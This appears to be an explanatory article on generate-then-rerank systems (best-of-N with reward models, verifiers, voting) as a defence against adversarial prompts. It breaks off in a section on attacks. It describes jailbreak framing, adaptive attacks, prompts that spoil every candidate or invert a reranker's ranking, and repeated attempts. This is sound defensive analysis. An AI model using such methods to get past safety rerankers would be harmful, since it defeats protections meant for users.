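# Generating several outputs and reranking them as a defence against adversarial prompts

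## What is a generate-then-rerank system, and what does it mean for one to be robust?

A generate-then-rerank system answers a prompt in two stages. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first writes several complete answers. A second component then scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the best score. Engineers have used this method since the late 1980s, first in speech recognition and later in translation, to reduce the ordinary mistakes that a single output may contain. Developers of AI assistants may also want to use it as a defence against manipulative prompts. If only some of the answers to such a prompt are harmful, a component that recognises the harmful ones could keep them from reaching the user. This use is harder to justify than the older one, because the person who writes the prompt can tailor it to both stages.

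### From prompt to output

The language model in the first stage is the generator, and each of its N complete outputs is a candidate. Candidates differ because the generator draws each next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns, so two runs on one prompt soon diverge. The reranker is the model or rule that scores the candidates, and a selection rule turns the scores into a decision. *Quit While You're Ahead* (2026), a paper on machine translation, writes the most common rule as

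ŷ = argmax r(h; s, C), taken over all h in C

where s is the input, C the set of candidates and r the score. The system computes r for every candidate h and returns the one with the highest value. With language models this rule usually goes by the name best-of-N.

Suppose somebody asks a household assistant whether bleach and vinegar are safe to use together in a bathroom. They are not, because mixing them gives off chlorine, a poisonous gas. The generator produces four candidate replies. One model gives each reply a quality score between 0 and 1, and a safety filter estimates the probability that it is harmful and rejects any reply scoring above 0.5. The replies and numbers here are invented.

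| Candidate | Quality score | Estimated probability of harm | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "No. Together they release chlorine gas. Use one or the other." | 0.81 | 0.03 | accepts |
| B. "Yes, they clean better together." | 0.35 | 0.91 | rejects |
| C. "It depends on the products. Check the labels." | 0.52 | 0.10 | accepts |
| D. "Yes, as long as you open a window. Spray, wait ten minutes and rinse for a streak-free finish." | 0.86 | 0.88 | rejects |

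If the system selects by quality score alone, it returns D, which is fluent, detailed and dangerous. If it filters first and then ranks by score, it removes B and D and returns A to the user. If the generator had produced only B and D, the filter would have left nothing to rank, and the system would have to send something anyway unless it had an abstention rule that let it return a refusal or no answer.

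Developers can also combine several scores into one. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) describes "tuned" reranking, in which the system multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. If safety is one term in such a sum, a high enough quality score can make up for a poor safety score. Filtering out outputs with low safety scores before ranking prevents this, but the outcome then depends heavily on where the developer sets the threshold.

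### What the reranker does differently from the generator

Researchers call a reranker of this kind discriminative, meaning that it evaluates a finished text, whereas the generator has to produce the text piece by piece. Collins and Koo, in *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing*, give an example from labelling words with their parts of speech. Almost every sentence contains a verb. A model that labels words one after another can use that fact only if each of its states records whether a verb has appeared yet, which doubles the number of states. A second model that evaluates the completed sentence needs just one extra feature, which is 1 if there is a verb and 0 if not.

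Some early chatbots chose a reply without a second judgement of the candidates. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), Google's Meena chatbot generated 20 candidates and returned the one to which it gave the highest probability. This filters out unlikely replies, but it does not protect against a bad reply that the generator rates as likely.

One argument for a separate judge is that checking is easier than writing. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, and add that a language model working word by word has no mechanism for correcting its own mistakes. They also found that a large generator with a small reranker did much better than a small generator with a large reranker. They take this as a hint that the reranker may rely on fairly coarse heuristics instead of checking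 each solution thoroughly. Such heuristics can be adequate for sorting a generator's ordinary output, but they are less reassuring when someone is looking for a wrong output that satisfies them.

### Kinds of reranker

A reward model learns from human preferences. At OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed people two summaries of the same Reddit post and asked which was better. They then trained a model to give each summary a number r by minimising

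−log σ(r(preferred summary) − r(other summary))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two numbers enters the formula, so adding a constant to the score of every summary of one post would change nothing. The score therefore ranks candidates for the same prompt without settling whether even the best of them is acceptable. A developer who wants the system to abstain needs some further way of drawing that line.

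An answer verifier scores solutions on an absolute scale. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a model to output the probability that a solution is correct. A solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning therefore counted as correct. *V-STaR* (2024) uses "outcome-supervised reward model" for such a verifier and "best-of-k" for best-of-N.

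A safety filter is narrower. It classifies each candidate as safe or unsafe but doesn't measure how good the reply is, so it treats A and C alike in the bathroom example. Developers can also use a general-purpose language model as a judge, with written instructions to score the candidates or name the best one. This avoids training a special model, but the candidates become part of the judge's prompt, which gives attackers a way to target the reranker.

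A reranker can also compare candidates directly. In *PairReranker*, Jiang, Lin and Ren (2022) trained a model that reads the input with two candidates and scores both. They shuffled the order of the candidates during training because it could change the result.

A system can also rerank without a second model, by measuring how much the candidates agree. For questions with a short definite answer, it returns the most frequent answer, a method known as self-consistency. *Lightweight reranking for language model generations* (Jain, Deoras and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea to longer outputs and illustrates it with three candidate programs that should delete certain characters from a string. One deletes the right characters but returns a list instead of a string. Another returns a string but deletes nothing, and the third does both correctly. The correct program agrees with each of the others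 on one property, so its agreement score is 2, while the two faulty programs score 1 each. The system therefore picks the correct program even though most of the candidates are wrong. This works because the faulty programs make different mistakes. If most candidates share a mistake, the system selects it, and a prompt that pushes the generator the same wrong way every time would have that effect.

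Whatever its kind, a reranker has to tell apart texts that look much alike. Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue*, point out that earlier work on chatbots often trained rerankers on bad replies picked at random, which is a poor rehearsal for choosing among several replies to the same message. They had people label actual candidates instead. (In search engines, "reranking" means reordering retrieved documents, which is a different use of the word.)

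### Origins

In *The N-Best Algorithm* (1989), Chow and Schwartz wanted to use grammar and meaning in speech recognition without searching through every possible sentence under every rule at once. Their recogniser listed the N most likely sentences, and slower components then rescored or filtered the list. In one list, the speaker's actual words, "Set chart switch resolution to high", ranked fifth, behind a top entry of "Set charts which resolution to five". Collins applied reranking to parsing, the analysis of sentence structure, in 2000, and he and Koo later reported a 13 per cent relative reduction in error. *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking* (Charniak and Johnson, 2005) improved the lists of 50 candidate parses. In translation, *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation* (Shen, Sarkar and Och, 2004) reranked lists of 1,000 candidates.

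The version for large language models dates from 2020 and 2021. In *Collaborative Storytelling with Large-scale Neural Language Models*, Nichols, Gao and Gomez (2020) used one copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to generate story continuations and another, trained on people's choices among continuations, to rank them. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N, with N as high as 2,048, to test their reward models. Cobbe and colleagues then found that, on school mathematics problems, picking the best of 100 solutions helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

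### Two ways to fail

According to *Quit While You're Ahead*, the result of reranking depends on the coverage of the candidate set and the accuracy of the reranker. Coverage fails when the set contains no good candidate. Chow and Schwartz found that when their speech recogniser used no grammar, the right sentence was missing from a list of 100 about 20 per cent of the time. With a weak statistical grammar, the right sentence was among the top 24 for 99 per cent of 215 test sentences. The grammar improved the generator enough to recover nearly all the missing sentences, which better reranking could not have done. Drawing more candidates also helps, by an amount that depends on how independent their errors are. When it doesn't help, the system can do no better than abstain.

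In a selection failure, a good candidate exists but the system does not return it. This happens when D beats A in the bathroom example, or when a filter wrongly rejects A and the system abstains. Jiang and colleagues scored news summaries by ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. GPT-3's default summaries scored 37.96, the best available candidates scored 45.46, and the reranker's choices scored 40.41, so the reranker captured about a third of the possible gain. The comparison puts the reranker at a disadvantage, because it had seen no GPT-3 output in training and the best candidates were identified using the human-written summaries.

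Generating more candidates can make selection worse. In an experiment with no attacker, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose until they drew about 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. They attributed the fall to the growing risk of finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

### Random errors and adversarial prompts

If a user says "bleach and vinegar" and the microphone picks up "beach and vinegar", the assistant has received a random input error. Like a typo, it wasn't chosen to make the system fail. Because such errors don't depend on how the system will respond to them, an engineer can measure the failure rate on a sample and expect a similar rate next month.

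An adversarial prompt is an input chosen to make a system produce an output it should not. A jailbreak is an adversarial prompt meant to make an assistant comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse, for instance by presenting a request for dangerous instructions as a scene in a play. Attackers keep only the wordings that work, so a system's past failure rate is a poor predictor of its future failure rate.

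How dangerous an attacker is depends on what they control. A hostile user controls the user's message. Someone else may control outside text that the assistant reads, such as a web page or an email, in which case the user can be the victim. Both kinds of attacker can influence the candidate outputs only through the generator. Attackers also differ in what they know about the reranker. One may be unaware of it, another may infer its habits from the system's replies, and a third may have a copy of it. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence, including the reranker. Prompts written against the generator alone do not test whether the system withstands adaptive attacks.

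An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If a jailbreak works once in a hundred tries on average and the tries are independent, an attacker with a hundred tries has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Researchers report an attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial prompts or attempts that yield the forbidden output, as judged by a stated grader. In this example, the rate is 1 per cent if each attempt is counted separately, but the expected rate is 63 per cent if a prompt counts as a success when any of its hundred attempts works.

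Farinhas, Li and Martins (2024), in *Reranking Laws for Language Generation*, provide notation that makes "robust" more precise. Each input q has a set of acceptable answers, and P_err(N; q) is the probability that a system with N candidates returns an answer outside that set. A system is robust to random input errors if P_err is low on average over the inputs that occur in use. It is robust to adversarial prompts if P_err stays low even on the worst input that an attacker with given knowledge and a given number of attempts can find. A limit on the worst case is also a limit on the average, as Farinhas and colleagues note, but the reverse does not hold. For example, a system that always fails on one prompt in a million has a very low average error, but anyone who knows that prompt can make it fail every time.

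Neither measure is enough without a check on usefulness, since an assistant that always abstains has an attack success rate of zero. Adiwardana and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem with a trivial bot they built, which answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Human raters judged 70 per cent of its replies sensible, against 62 per cent for DialoGPT, a real chatbot, although none of the trivial bot's replies was specific to the conversation. A reranker that rewards only harmlessness would favour such replies, so a claim of robustness has to include how often the system abstains or evades on innocent prompts.

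## Why does choosing among several outputs reduce random errors?

If a generator gives an unacceptable answer 30 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, eight answers will all be unacceptable only about once in 15,000 prompts. A reranker that never missed a good answer would then make a mediocre generator very reliable. Real systems gain much less, because rerankers make mistakes and candidates from one generator tend to fail on the same prompts. Farinhas and colleagues worked out how much each of these problems reduces the gain.

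### Candidates as copies of a message

The model comes from communication theory. Engineers who send data over an unreliable line can transmit every bit three times and let the receiver take a majority vote. If the line corrupts one bit in a hundred at random, the vote goes wrong only about three times in 10,000.

In the model, a sender starts with N acceptable answers to a prompt and transmits each one over its own noisy channel. The noise makes some of them unacceptable. The reranker is the receiver, and it picks one of the N texts that arrive, which are called the candidates. The noise represents whatever makes the generator err, though a real language model doesn't start with N good answers and then damage them. The noise doesn't affect the prompt. Success is easier than in ordinary data transmission because the receiver doesn't have to recover one particular message. It can pick a paraphrase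 of a correct translation, or a different program that behaves the same way.

Let ε be the probability that a single candidate is unacceptable. A perfect reranker returns an acceptable candidate whenever there is one, so it fails only if all N are unacceptable. If the candidates are independent, the probability of that is

P_err = ε^N

which is about 0.007 per cent for ε = 0.3 and N = 8. A reranker that picks at random fails with probability ε however many candidates it has. Drawing more outputs achieves nothing by itself, then, and the whole gain comes from the choice.

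### How good the reranker has to be

Farinhas and colleagues describe an imperfect reranker with the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings. It assumes a true order of the candidates from best to worst, with every acceptable one above every unacceptable one. The reranker's order may differ from this, and each swap of neighbouring candidates needed to turn it into the true order multiplies its probability by e^−λ. The reranker is random if e^−λ is 1 and almost perfect if e^−λ is near 0.

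The reranker returns only the candidate it ranks first. The best candidate is the most likely to be ranked first, and each step down the true order multiplies that probability by e^−λ. With e^−λ = 0.5 and eight candidates, the reranker returns the best one 50 per cent of the time, the second best 25 per cent and the third best 13 per cent.

The error rate follows in two steps. Write ρ for e^−λ, and suppose that K of the N candidates are unacceptable. They fill the last K places in the true order, and the chance that the reranker picks one of them is

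(ρ^(N−K) − ρ^N) / (1 − ρ^N)

K varies from one set of candidates to the next, so the second step averages over it. In the term ρ^(N−K), each acceptable candidate contributes a factor ρ and each unacceptable one a factor 1, so the average for independent candidates is [ρ(1 − ε) + ε]^N. This gives

P_err = ([ρ(1 − ε) + ε]^N − ρ^N) / (1 − ρ^N)

For ε = 0.3, ρ = 0.5 and N = 8, the square bracket equals 0.65 and the error is 2.8 per cent. That is about 400 times the error of a perfect reranker, but still less than a tenth of the generator's own error rate. As N grows, each extra candidate multiplies the error by roughly 0.65, as it would for a perfect reranker with a generator that failed 65 per cent of the time.

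It would be natural to conclude that any reranker better than chance will get there in the end. Farinhas and colleagues give a counterexample. Suppose the chance of picking the candidate in true position j is proportional to N − j + 1. With eight candidates, the best has 8 chances in 36 and the worst has 1 in 36, so the reranker clearly prefers good candidates. Its error rate is

P_err = (ε(1 − ε) + Nε² + ε) / (N + 1)

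For ε = 0.3, the failure probability is 13.7 per cent with eight candidates and 9.4 per cent with a hundred, and it never falls below ε², or 9 per cent. For long lists, this reranker does about as well as taking two candidates at random and keeping the better one, which fails whenever both are bad. A Mallows reranker with ρ = 0.5 returns the best candidate about half the time however long the list is, whereas this reranker's chance of doing so drops from 22 per cent with eight candidates to 2 per cent with a hundred. A reranker benefits from a growing list only if it keeps finding the top few candidates, and its accuracy on pairs does not necessarily show whether it can.

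A reranker can also be good at a task that differs slightly from the one it has to do. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a discriminator to tell human writing from a language model's output, word by word. They then drew 100 samples for each prompt in LAMBADA, a test in which a model has to supply the last word of a passage, and ranked them once by the discriminator's estimate that a human had written them and once by the language model's own probabilities. The language model's probabilities ranked the answers much better, even though the discriminator had seemed able to spot poor machine text.

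Askell and colleagues explain why this should happen. Let P be the probability that a human writes a given word in a given place and P_θ the probability that the model does. If half of all words come from humans, an ideal discriminator outputs

D = P / (P + P_θ)

which depends only on the ratio of P to P_θ. Take two invented candidates for a missing word. People write the first 60 per cent of the time and the model 70 per cent of the time, so D is 0.46. People write the second 2 per cent of the time and the model 0.5 per cent of the time, so D is 0.8. The discriminator prefers the second, although the first is thirty times as likely to be what a person would write. Its verdict is correct as a judgement about authorship, but it is the wrong quantity for ranking. Multiplying D / (1 − D) by P_θ recovers P, and when Askell and colleagues combined the two models in this way, the ranking improved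 on the language model's own. The discriminator did hold useful information, but only as a correction to the generator's probabilities.

### Candidates that go wrong together

Independence is the least realistic assumption so far. All N candidates come from the same generator and prompt, so a prompt that causes an error in the first candidate will often cause errors in the rest. Farinhas and colleagues model this with an error rate τ that varies from case to case and averages ε, and they treat the candidates as independent once τ is fixed. Their experiments average over many problems, so τ effectively measures how hard a problem is for the generator.

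They let τ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β and a mean of α / (α + β). With α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, the mean is 0.3, as before, but the values cluster near 0 and 1. A candidate is wrong less than a tenth of the time on 43 per cent of prompts, and more than nine-tenths of the time on nearly 8 per cent. A few extra candidates are enough for the easy prompts but make little difference to the hardest ones, which an attacker would look for.

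A perfect reranker now fails with a probability equal to the average of τ^N, which for a Beta distribution is

P_err = α/(α+β) × (α+1)/(α+β+1) × … × (α+N−1)/(α+β+N−1)

For N = 8 the product is 0.3/1 × 1.3/2 × 2.3/3 × … × 7.3/8, or 7.7 per cent. The second candidate cuts the error by 35 per cent, but the eighth cuts it by only 9 per cent. For large N the error follows a power law proportional to N^−β, so doubling the number of candidates multiplies the error by about 0.62. If the candidates were independent, each extra one would multiply the error by 0.3.

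The table applies these formulas to a generator with an average error rate of 30 per cent. The last row combines both imperfections by averaging the Mallows formula over the Beta distribution.

| Candidates | Reranker | Error with N = 8 | N needed for an error below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Random | 30% | Impossible |
| Independent | Chance proportional to N − j + 1 | 13.7% | Impossible |
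| Independent | Mallows, e^−λ = 0.5 | 2.8% | 11 |
| Independent | Perfect | 0.007% | 4 |
| Dependent, α = 0.3, β = 0.7 | Perfect | 7.7% | About 150 |
| Dependent, α = 0.3, β = 0.7 | Mallows, e^−λ = 0.5 | 13.4% | About 300 |

In this example, dependence among the candidates does more harm than a reranker that misses the best candidate half the time. If α shrinks towards 0 while the average stays at 0.3, the candidates for each prompt become either all correct or all wrong, so reranking is useless. If α grows without limit, the candidates become independent again.

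More encouragingly, Farinhas and colleagues also prove that if a reranker drives the error to zero with independent candidates, it does so with dependent ones too, provided τ follows a smooth distribution. This condition excludes the possibility that a fixed share of prompts always yields bad candidates. If 2 per cent of prompts did, the error couldn't drop below 2 per cent. The result concerns the limit of infinitely many candidates, and they warn that a large improvement may require a large N.

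### How well the curves fit real systems

To test the theory on code, Farinhas and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder 7B, a code-generation model, to write 200 candidate programs for each of 400 Python problems. Their reranker ran every candidate on one test input, discarded those that crashed and took a majority vote among the outputs. A program counted as acceptable if it passed all three of the problem's tests. They fitted the curves to half of the problems and compared them with the results on the other half.

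The translation experiment used English sentences about COVID-19, with 50 candidates for each from TowerInstruct 13B, in Portuguese, Spanish and Russian. One reranker, CometKiwi, estimates the quality of a translation without a human translation for comparison. The other, minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, picks the candidate that is most similar on average to the others. Human ratings of every candidate would have cost too much, so a translation counted as unacceptable if it scored below 0.85 on COMET-22, an automatic measure that uses a human translation as its reference.

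The Mallows model underestimates how often these rerankers pick bad candidates. The fits instead use the more general Zipf-Mandelbrot model, in which the chance of picking a candidate falls more slowly towards the bottom of the list. An extra parameter, γ, controls how slowly. At γ = 1 the model is the same as Mallows, and lower values make bad picks more common. The error still goes to zero as N grows, but more slowly.

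| Task | Reranker | α | β | γ | e^−λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Majority vote on program outputs | 0.1 | 0.309 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Translation | MBR with COMET-22 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.182 | 0.001 |
| Translation | CometKiwi | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

With γ so low, a reranker can be far from perfect even when e^−λ is tiny. For 200 candidates, the fitted values for code give the top candidate only about one chance in six. Two of the three γ values are also almost zero, the lowest the model allows, which may mean that the real rerankers have even heavier tails than the formula can express.

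The values of α and β show how strongly the candidates depend on one another. For code, they imply that a single program fails 24 per cent of the time and that a perfect reranker with 200 candidates would still fail about 4 per cent of the time. If the candidates were independent, the reranker would need only three to do better. For translation, a perfect reranker with 50 candidates would reduce the failure rate from 18 per cent to just under 3 per cent.

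The curves for the real rerankers follow the data well on the unseen problems. The curve for a perfect reranker on code fits less well, partly because failures are so rare at large N that the measured rate moves in visible steps. Fitting each language pair separately made the curves somewhat less accurate on new sentences, most of all for Spanish. Two further tests, which used a vote over the answers to arithmetic and common-sense questions, showed the same trends. MBR had fewer failures than CometKiwi in the translation test, but MBR maximised the same measure that defined a failure. The paper also concedes that nobody can tell in advance whether either ranking model will suit a given reranker. The laws are therefore better at extending a measured curve than at predicting how a new system will behave.

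The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Random sampling makes the candidates differ, but it also introduces errors. The usual alternative is greedy decoding, in which the generator always takes the most probable next word. *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models* (Farinhas, de Souza and Martins, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, gives results for both. These are its results for English to German on BLEURT, an automatic quality measure that the reranker, CometKiwi, did not use.

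| Generator and sampling | One random sample | Greedy output | CometKiwi's choice from 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, fully random | 36.0 | 62.9 | 65.3 |
| LLaMA 7B, less random | 55.7 | 62.9 | 71.9 |
| ChatGPT, fully random | 76.7 | 77.2 | 78.1 |

With fully random sampling, reranking nearly doubled LLaMA's score, but almost all of the increase made up for points lost to the sampling itself. Less random sampling gave a much better result because it lowered each candidate's error rate, though it presumably also reduced variety. ChatGPT, the strongest generator in the three rows, gained about one point over its greedy output.

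### When wrong answers agree

In the formulas, the reranker's skill is the same on every prompt. A majority vote's accuracy varies from prompt to prompt because it depends on the answers being judged. Voting makes the generator's usual answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is correct. If a generator gets a yes-or-no question right 60 per cent of the time, a vote among nine independent samples is right 73 per cent of the time, but if the generator is right only 40 per cent of the time, the vote is right only 27 per cent of the time.

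This happens often on hard questions. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites 2026 work by Bahuguna on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57 per cent of the questions for one model and 66 per cent for another. Althoubi also cites an experiment by Ding in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was wrong 48 per cent of the time on such questions even when more than four-fifths of its samples agreed. That figure is approximate because the data came from runs that students submitted separately, without a record of the exact model version.

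When there are more than two possible answers, the result also depends on how scattered the wrong ones are. Althoubi therefore measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the probability that two wrong samples drawn at random agree is the sum of

n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

over all the wrong answers. Suppose five samples are wrong, three of them say 12, and the other two say 15 and 40. The measure is then (3 × 2) / (5 × 4), or 0.3.

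Althoubi tested whether models make more uniform mistakes when they write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Comparing different models can't settle this, because they also differ in size and training. Althoubi therefore used Qwen3, a family of open models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, and ran two sizes both ways on five sets of problems, with eight samples per problem.

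In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was switched on. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the measure of agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model, and the number of distinct answers fell from 522 to 339. On GPQA-Diamond, the measure rose from 0.65 to 0.77. Several of the individual differences could be due to chance, so the conclusion depends on all ten being in the same direction. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes failed on different problems. When Althoubi kept only the problems on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers, agreement was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

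Voting was still at least as useful overall. With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37 to 14 per cent. On these problems, the spread of wrong answers can decide the vote. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. In terms of the Beta model, reasoning lowers the average error rate but makes the remaining errors harder to outvote.

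Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by the model's confidence, on eight models and five sets of problems. None of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote after correction for the number of tests. The study is a single-author preprint and covers models of up to 32 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. It still suggests that voting needs to be combined with a judge that has some independent way of recognising a right answer.

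### When the input is faulty

The errors discussed so far come from the generator. When the prompt itself is faulty, all N candidates are generated from the same faulty input, and whether reranking helps depends partly on whether the reranker also uses the prompt. A vote over final answers doesn't use it, so the fault can affect the vote only through the candidates. A judge that sees the prompt can check each candidate against it, but the fault can also mislead the judge.

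The clearest measurements concern irrelevant information. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used 100 school mathematics problems that at least one of the tested methods could solve, and made many variants of each by adding one irrelevant sentence. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts Maria two months, and the question is how much she will spend on soap in a year. The added sentence is about her neighbour, who buys shampoo every ten months. The right answer is $48, but one output had Maria buying soap every ten months and gave $960.

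They compared a single greedy output with a majority vote over 20 samples, using OpenAI's Codex model and four ways of prompting it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Prompting method | Clean problem, one output | Clean problem, vote of 20 | Irrelevant sentence, one output | Irrelevant sentence, vote of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worked example | 95.0 | 96.0 | 72.4 | 88.1 |
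| Example that splits the problem into parts | 94.0 | 99.0 | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| Example solved by a short program | 83.0 | 91.0 | 54.4 | 74.6 |
| No example, "Let's think step by step" | 44.0 | 76.0 | 29.0 | 64.3 |

Voting also raised accuracy on the clean problems, so the fairest measure of robustness is the gap in accuracy between the clean and faulty versions. With one worked example, the irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy by 22.6 points without voting and by 7.9 points with it. The gap shrank for all four methods, though only slightly for one of them. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information took less computation but helped less, raising accuracy with one worked example from 72.4 to 77.8 per cent.

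For the first two methods, the 20 samples included the correct answer for 99.7 per cent of the problems. With one worked example, the vote still failed on 11.9 per cent, even though nearly all of those problems had a correct answer among their samples. All 20 samples were wrong on 0.3 per cent of the problems, which shows how dependent the samples were. Even if half of all samples were wrong, 20 independent ones would all be wrong on only about one problem in a million.

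Shi and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which counts a problem as solved only if the system solves every variant of it. The best method with voting scored 45 per cent on this measure. Against an attacker who could choose the irrelevant sentence, the system's accuracy would be closer to this figure than to the average.

A judge that reads the problem could in principle notice that a solution has used an irrelevant number. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of irrelevant material in computer-generated problems. On five-step problems, GPT-4.1 got every step right 26 per cent of the time with one irrelevant item and 2 per cent with fifteen.

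As the judge, Yang and colleagues used a process reward model, which scores a solution after each step rather than only at the end. The generator proposed several next steps, and the search kept and extended the partial solutions with the highest scores. The judge read the problem with all its distractions, but unlike most rerankers, it had been trained on solutions to this kind of problem, in which a program had marked the first mistake and everything after it as wrong. They tested it only with small generators, all trained from Llama 3.2 1B, on problems with irrelevant material.

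| Generator's training problems | Up to 15 steps, without judge | Up to 15 steps, with judge | 16 to 22 steps, without judge | 16 to 22 steps, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No irrelevant material | 35.9% | 36.4% | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| A moderate amount | 65.8% | 70.1% | 7.2% | 13.5% |
| A large amount | 78.0% | 79.5% | 18.6% | 24.2% |

The judge helped in every case, most clearly on problems longer than any the generator had been trained on, but training the generator mattered far more. On the shorter problems, training on a large amount of irrelevant material more than doubled the generator's accuracy, while the judge added half a point to the untrained generator and a point and a half to the trained one. When the generator misinterprets the problem in nearly every attempt, even a well-trained judge has few correct answers to choose from.

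Translation is a case where reading a damaged input does the judge little harm. Farinhas and colleagues (2023) report that combining several candidates reduced hallucinations, meaning translated content that the source does not support, and so made the system more robust to disturbances in the source sentence. The judge, CometKiwi, reads the source, so any damage reaches it too. But it can still detect that a translation about something else entirely is a poor match, even when the source is garbled.

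A small fault that changes the meaning is harder to deal with. If a typo turns "do not mix" into "do now mix", the most faithful translation is also the most dangerous, and a judge that compares it with the source will give it a high score. Similarly, if the assistant mishears "bleach and vinegar" as "beach and vinegar", every candidate reply answers the wrong question, and a reranker that reads the same transcript has no basis for rejecting them. Chow and Schwartz's method chooses earlier, among the recogniser's several transcripts of the same sound, one of which may contain "bleach".

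## What changes when someone chooses the input to cause a failure?

Reranking reduces random errors because most prompts produce at least one good candidate and the reranker can usually find it. Both hold on average over prompts that were not chosen to cause a failure. An attacker looks for the exceptions, where every candidate is bad or the reranker misses the good one, and can keep looking after each failed attempt.

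### Prompts that spoil every candidate

All N candidates answer the same prompt. Suppose that every candidate is bad on a share m of prompts, while on the others each candidate is independently bad with probability ε. A perfect reranker then fails with probability

P_err = m + (1 − m)ε^N

Adding candidates shrinks only the second term. With m = 0.01 and ε = 0.2, the error is 20.8 per cent with one candidate, 1.2 per cent with four, and 1.0 per cent with eight or more.

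In ordinary use, a developer might tolerate an m of 1 per cent. But if someone finds a prompt in that 1 per cent and sends nothing else, m is 100 per cent for their traffic and reranking has no effect on it.

An adversarial prompt can weaken the defence without spoiling every candidate. If each candidate for a given prompt is bad with probability τ, a perfect reranker choosing among N candidates has an error of τ^N. Getting that error below 1 per cent takes 7 candidates when τ is 0.5, 44 when it is 0.9 and 459 when it is 0.99. An attacker who raises τ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore forces the defender to generate about ten times as many candidates to stay below 1 per cent.

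Drawing the candidates from several different generators lowers the minimum failure rate that reranking can achieve, since a prompt then has to make all of them fail. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compares the replies of seven models to 6,000 prompts. At least one model gave a harmful reply to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so on only 18, or 0.3 per cent of the set. If the models had failed independently, however, the expected number would be practically zero, because only 3.7 per cent of all the replies were harmful. Related models are also poor backups for one another. On 43 prompts, all three models from Google's Gemma family failed while every model from the other families gave a safe reply.

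### Prompts that mislead the reranker

Farinhas and colleagues give a general error formula that holds for any reranker with a fixed pattern of choices. Let η_j be the probability that the reranker returns the candidate in true position j, where position 1 is the best. With the K bad candidates in the last places, as before, the error is

P_err = Σ_K C(N, K) ε^K (1 − ε)^(N−K) × (η_(N−K+1) + … + η_N)

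where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K candidates out of N. The η_j are constants in this formula. If a prompt changes them, the error changes too, even when the generator is no more likely to produce a bad candidate than before. The table shows how much this matters when each of eight candidates has a 20 per cent chance of being bad.

| What the reranker returns | Error |
|---|---|
| Always the best candidate (perfect ranking) | 0.0003% |
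| The best half the time, the second best a quarter of the time, and so on | 1.3% |
| Any candidate with equal probability (random ranking) | 20% |
| The worst half the time, the second worst a quarter of the time, and so on | 57% |
| Always the worst candidate (inverted ranking) | 83% |

With inverted ranking, the system fails if any of the eight candidates is bad, which has probability 1 − 0.8^8, or about 83 per cent. Adding candidates raises the failure rate, from 36 per cent with two to 99.9 per cent with 32.

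A reranker is unlikely to invert its ranking on every prompt, but inverting it on a minority of them can be enough to cancel the benefit. If the ranking is perfect on 76 per cent of attack prompts and inverted on the other 24 per cent, the system fails as often as it would with a single output. An attacker who can tell which prompts invert the ranking will use only those.

Inversion can happen even if the attacker does not know the reranker exists. For example, a reward model may favour complete, detailed answers, which is sensible for most prompts. But when a prompt asks for dangerous instructions, the most complete answer is the worst and a brief refusal is the best, so the model favours the wrong output. An adaptive attacker can also exploit specific flaws that researchers have measured in reward models.

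A prompt can also make a reranker less reliable by making good candidates scarce. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) analyses a reranker whose scores contain random estimation errors. If the number of good candidates is fixed, adding bad ones can never lower the chance that the reranker picks a bad candidate with an acceptable score, because each added candidate may get a high score by luck. Extra samples normally include some good candidates too, but very few when the prompt's τ is close to 1.

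### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then k attempts produce at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

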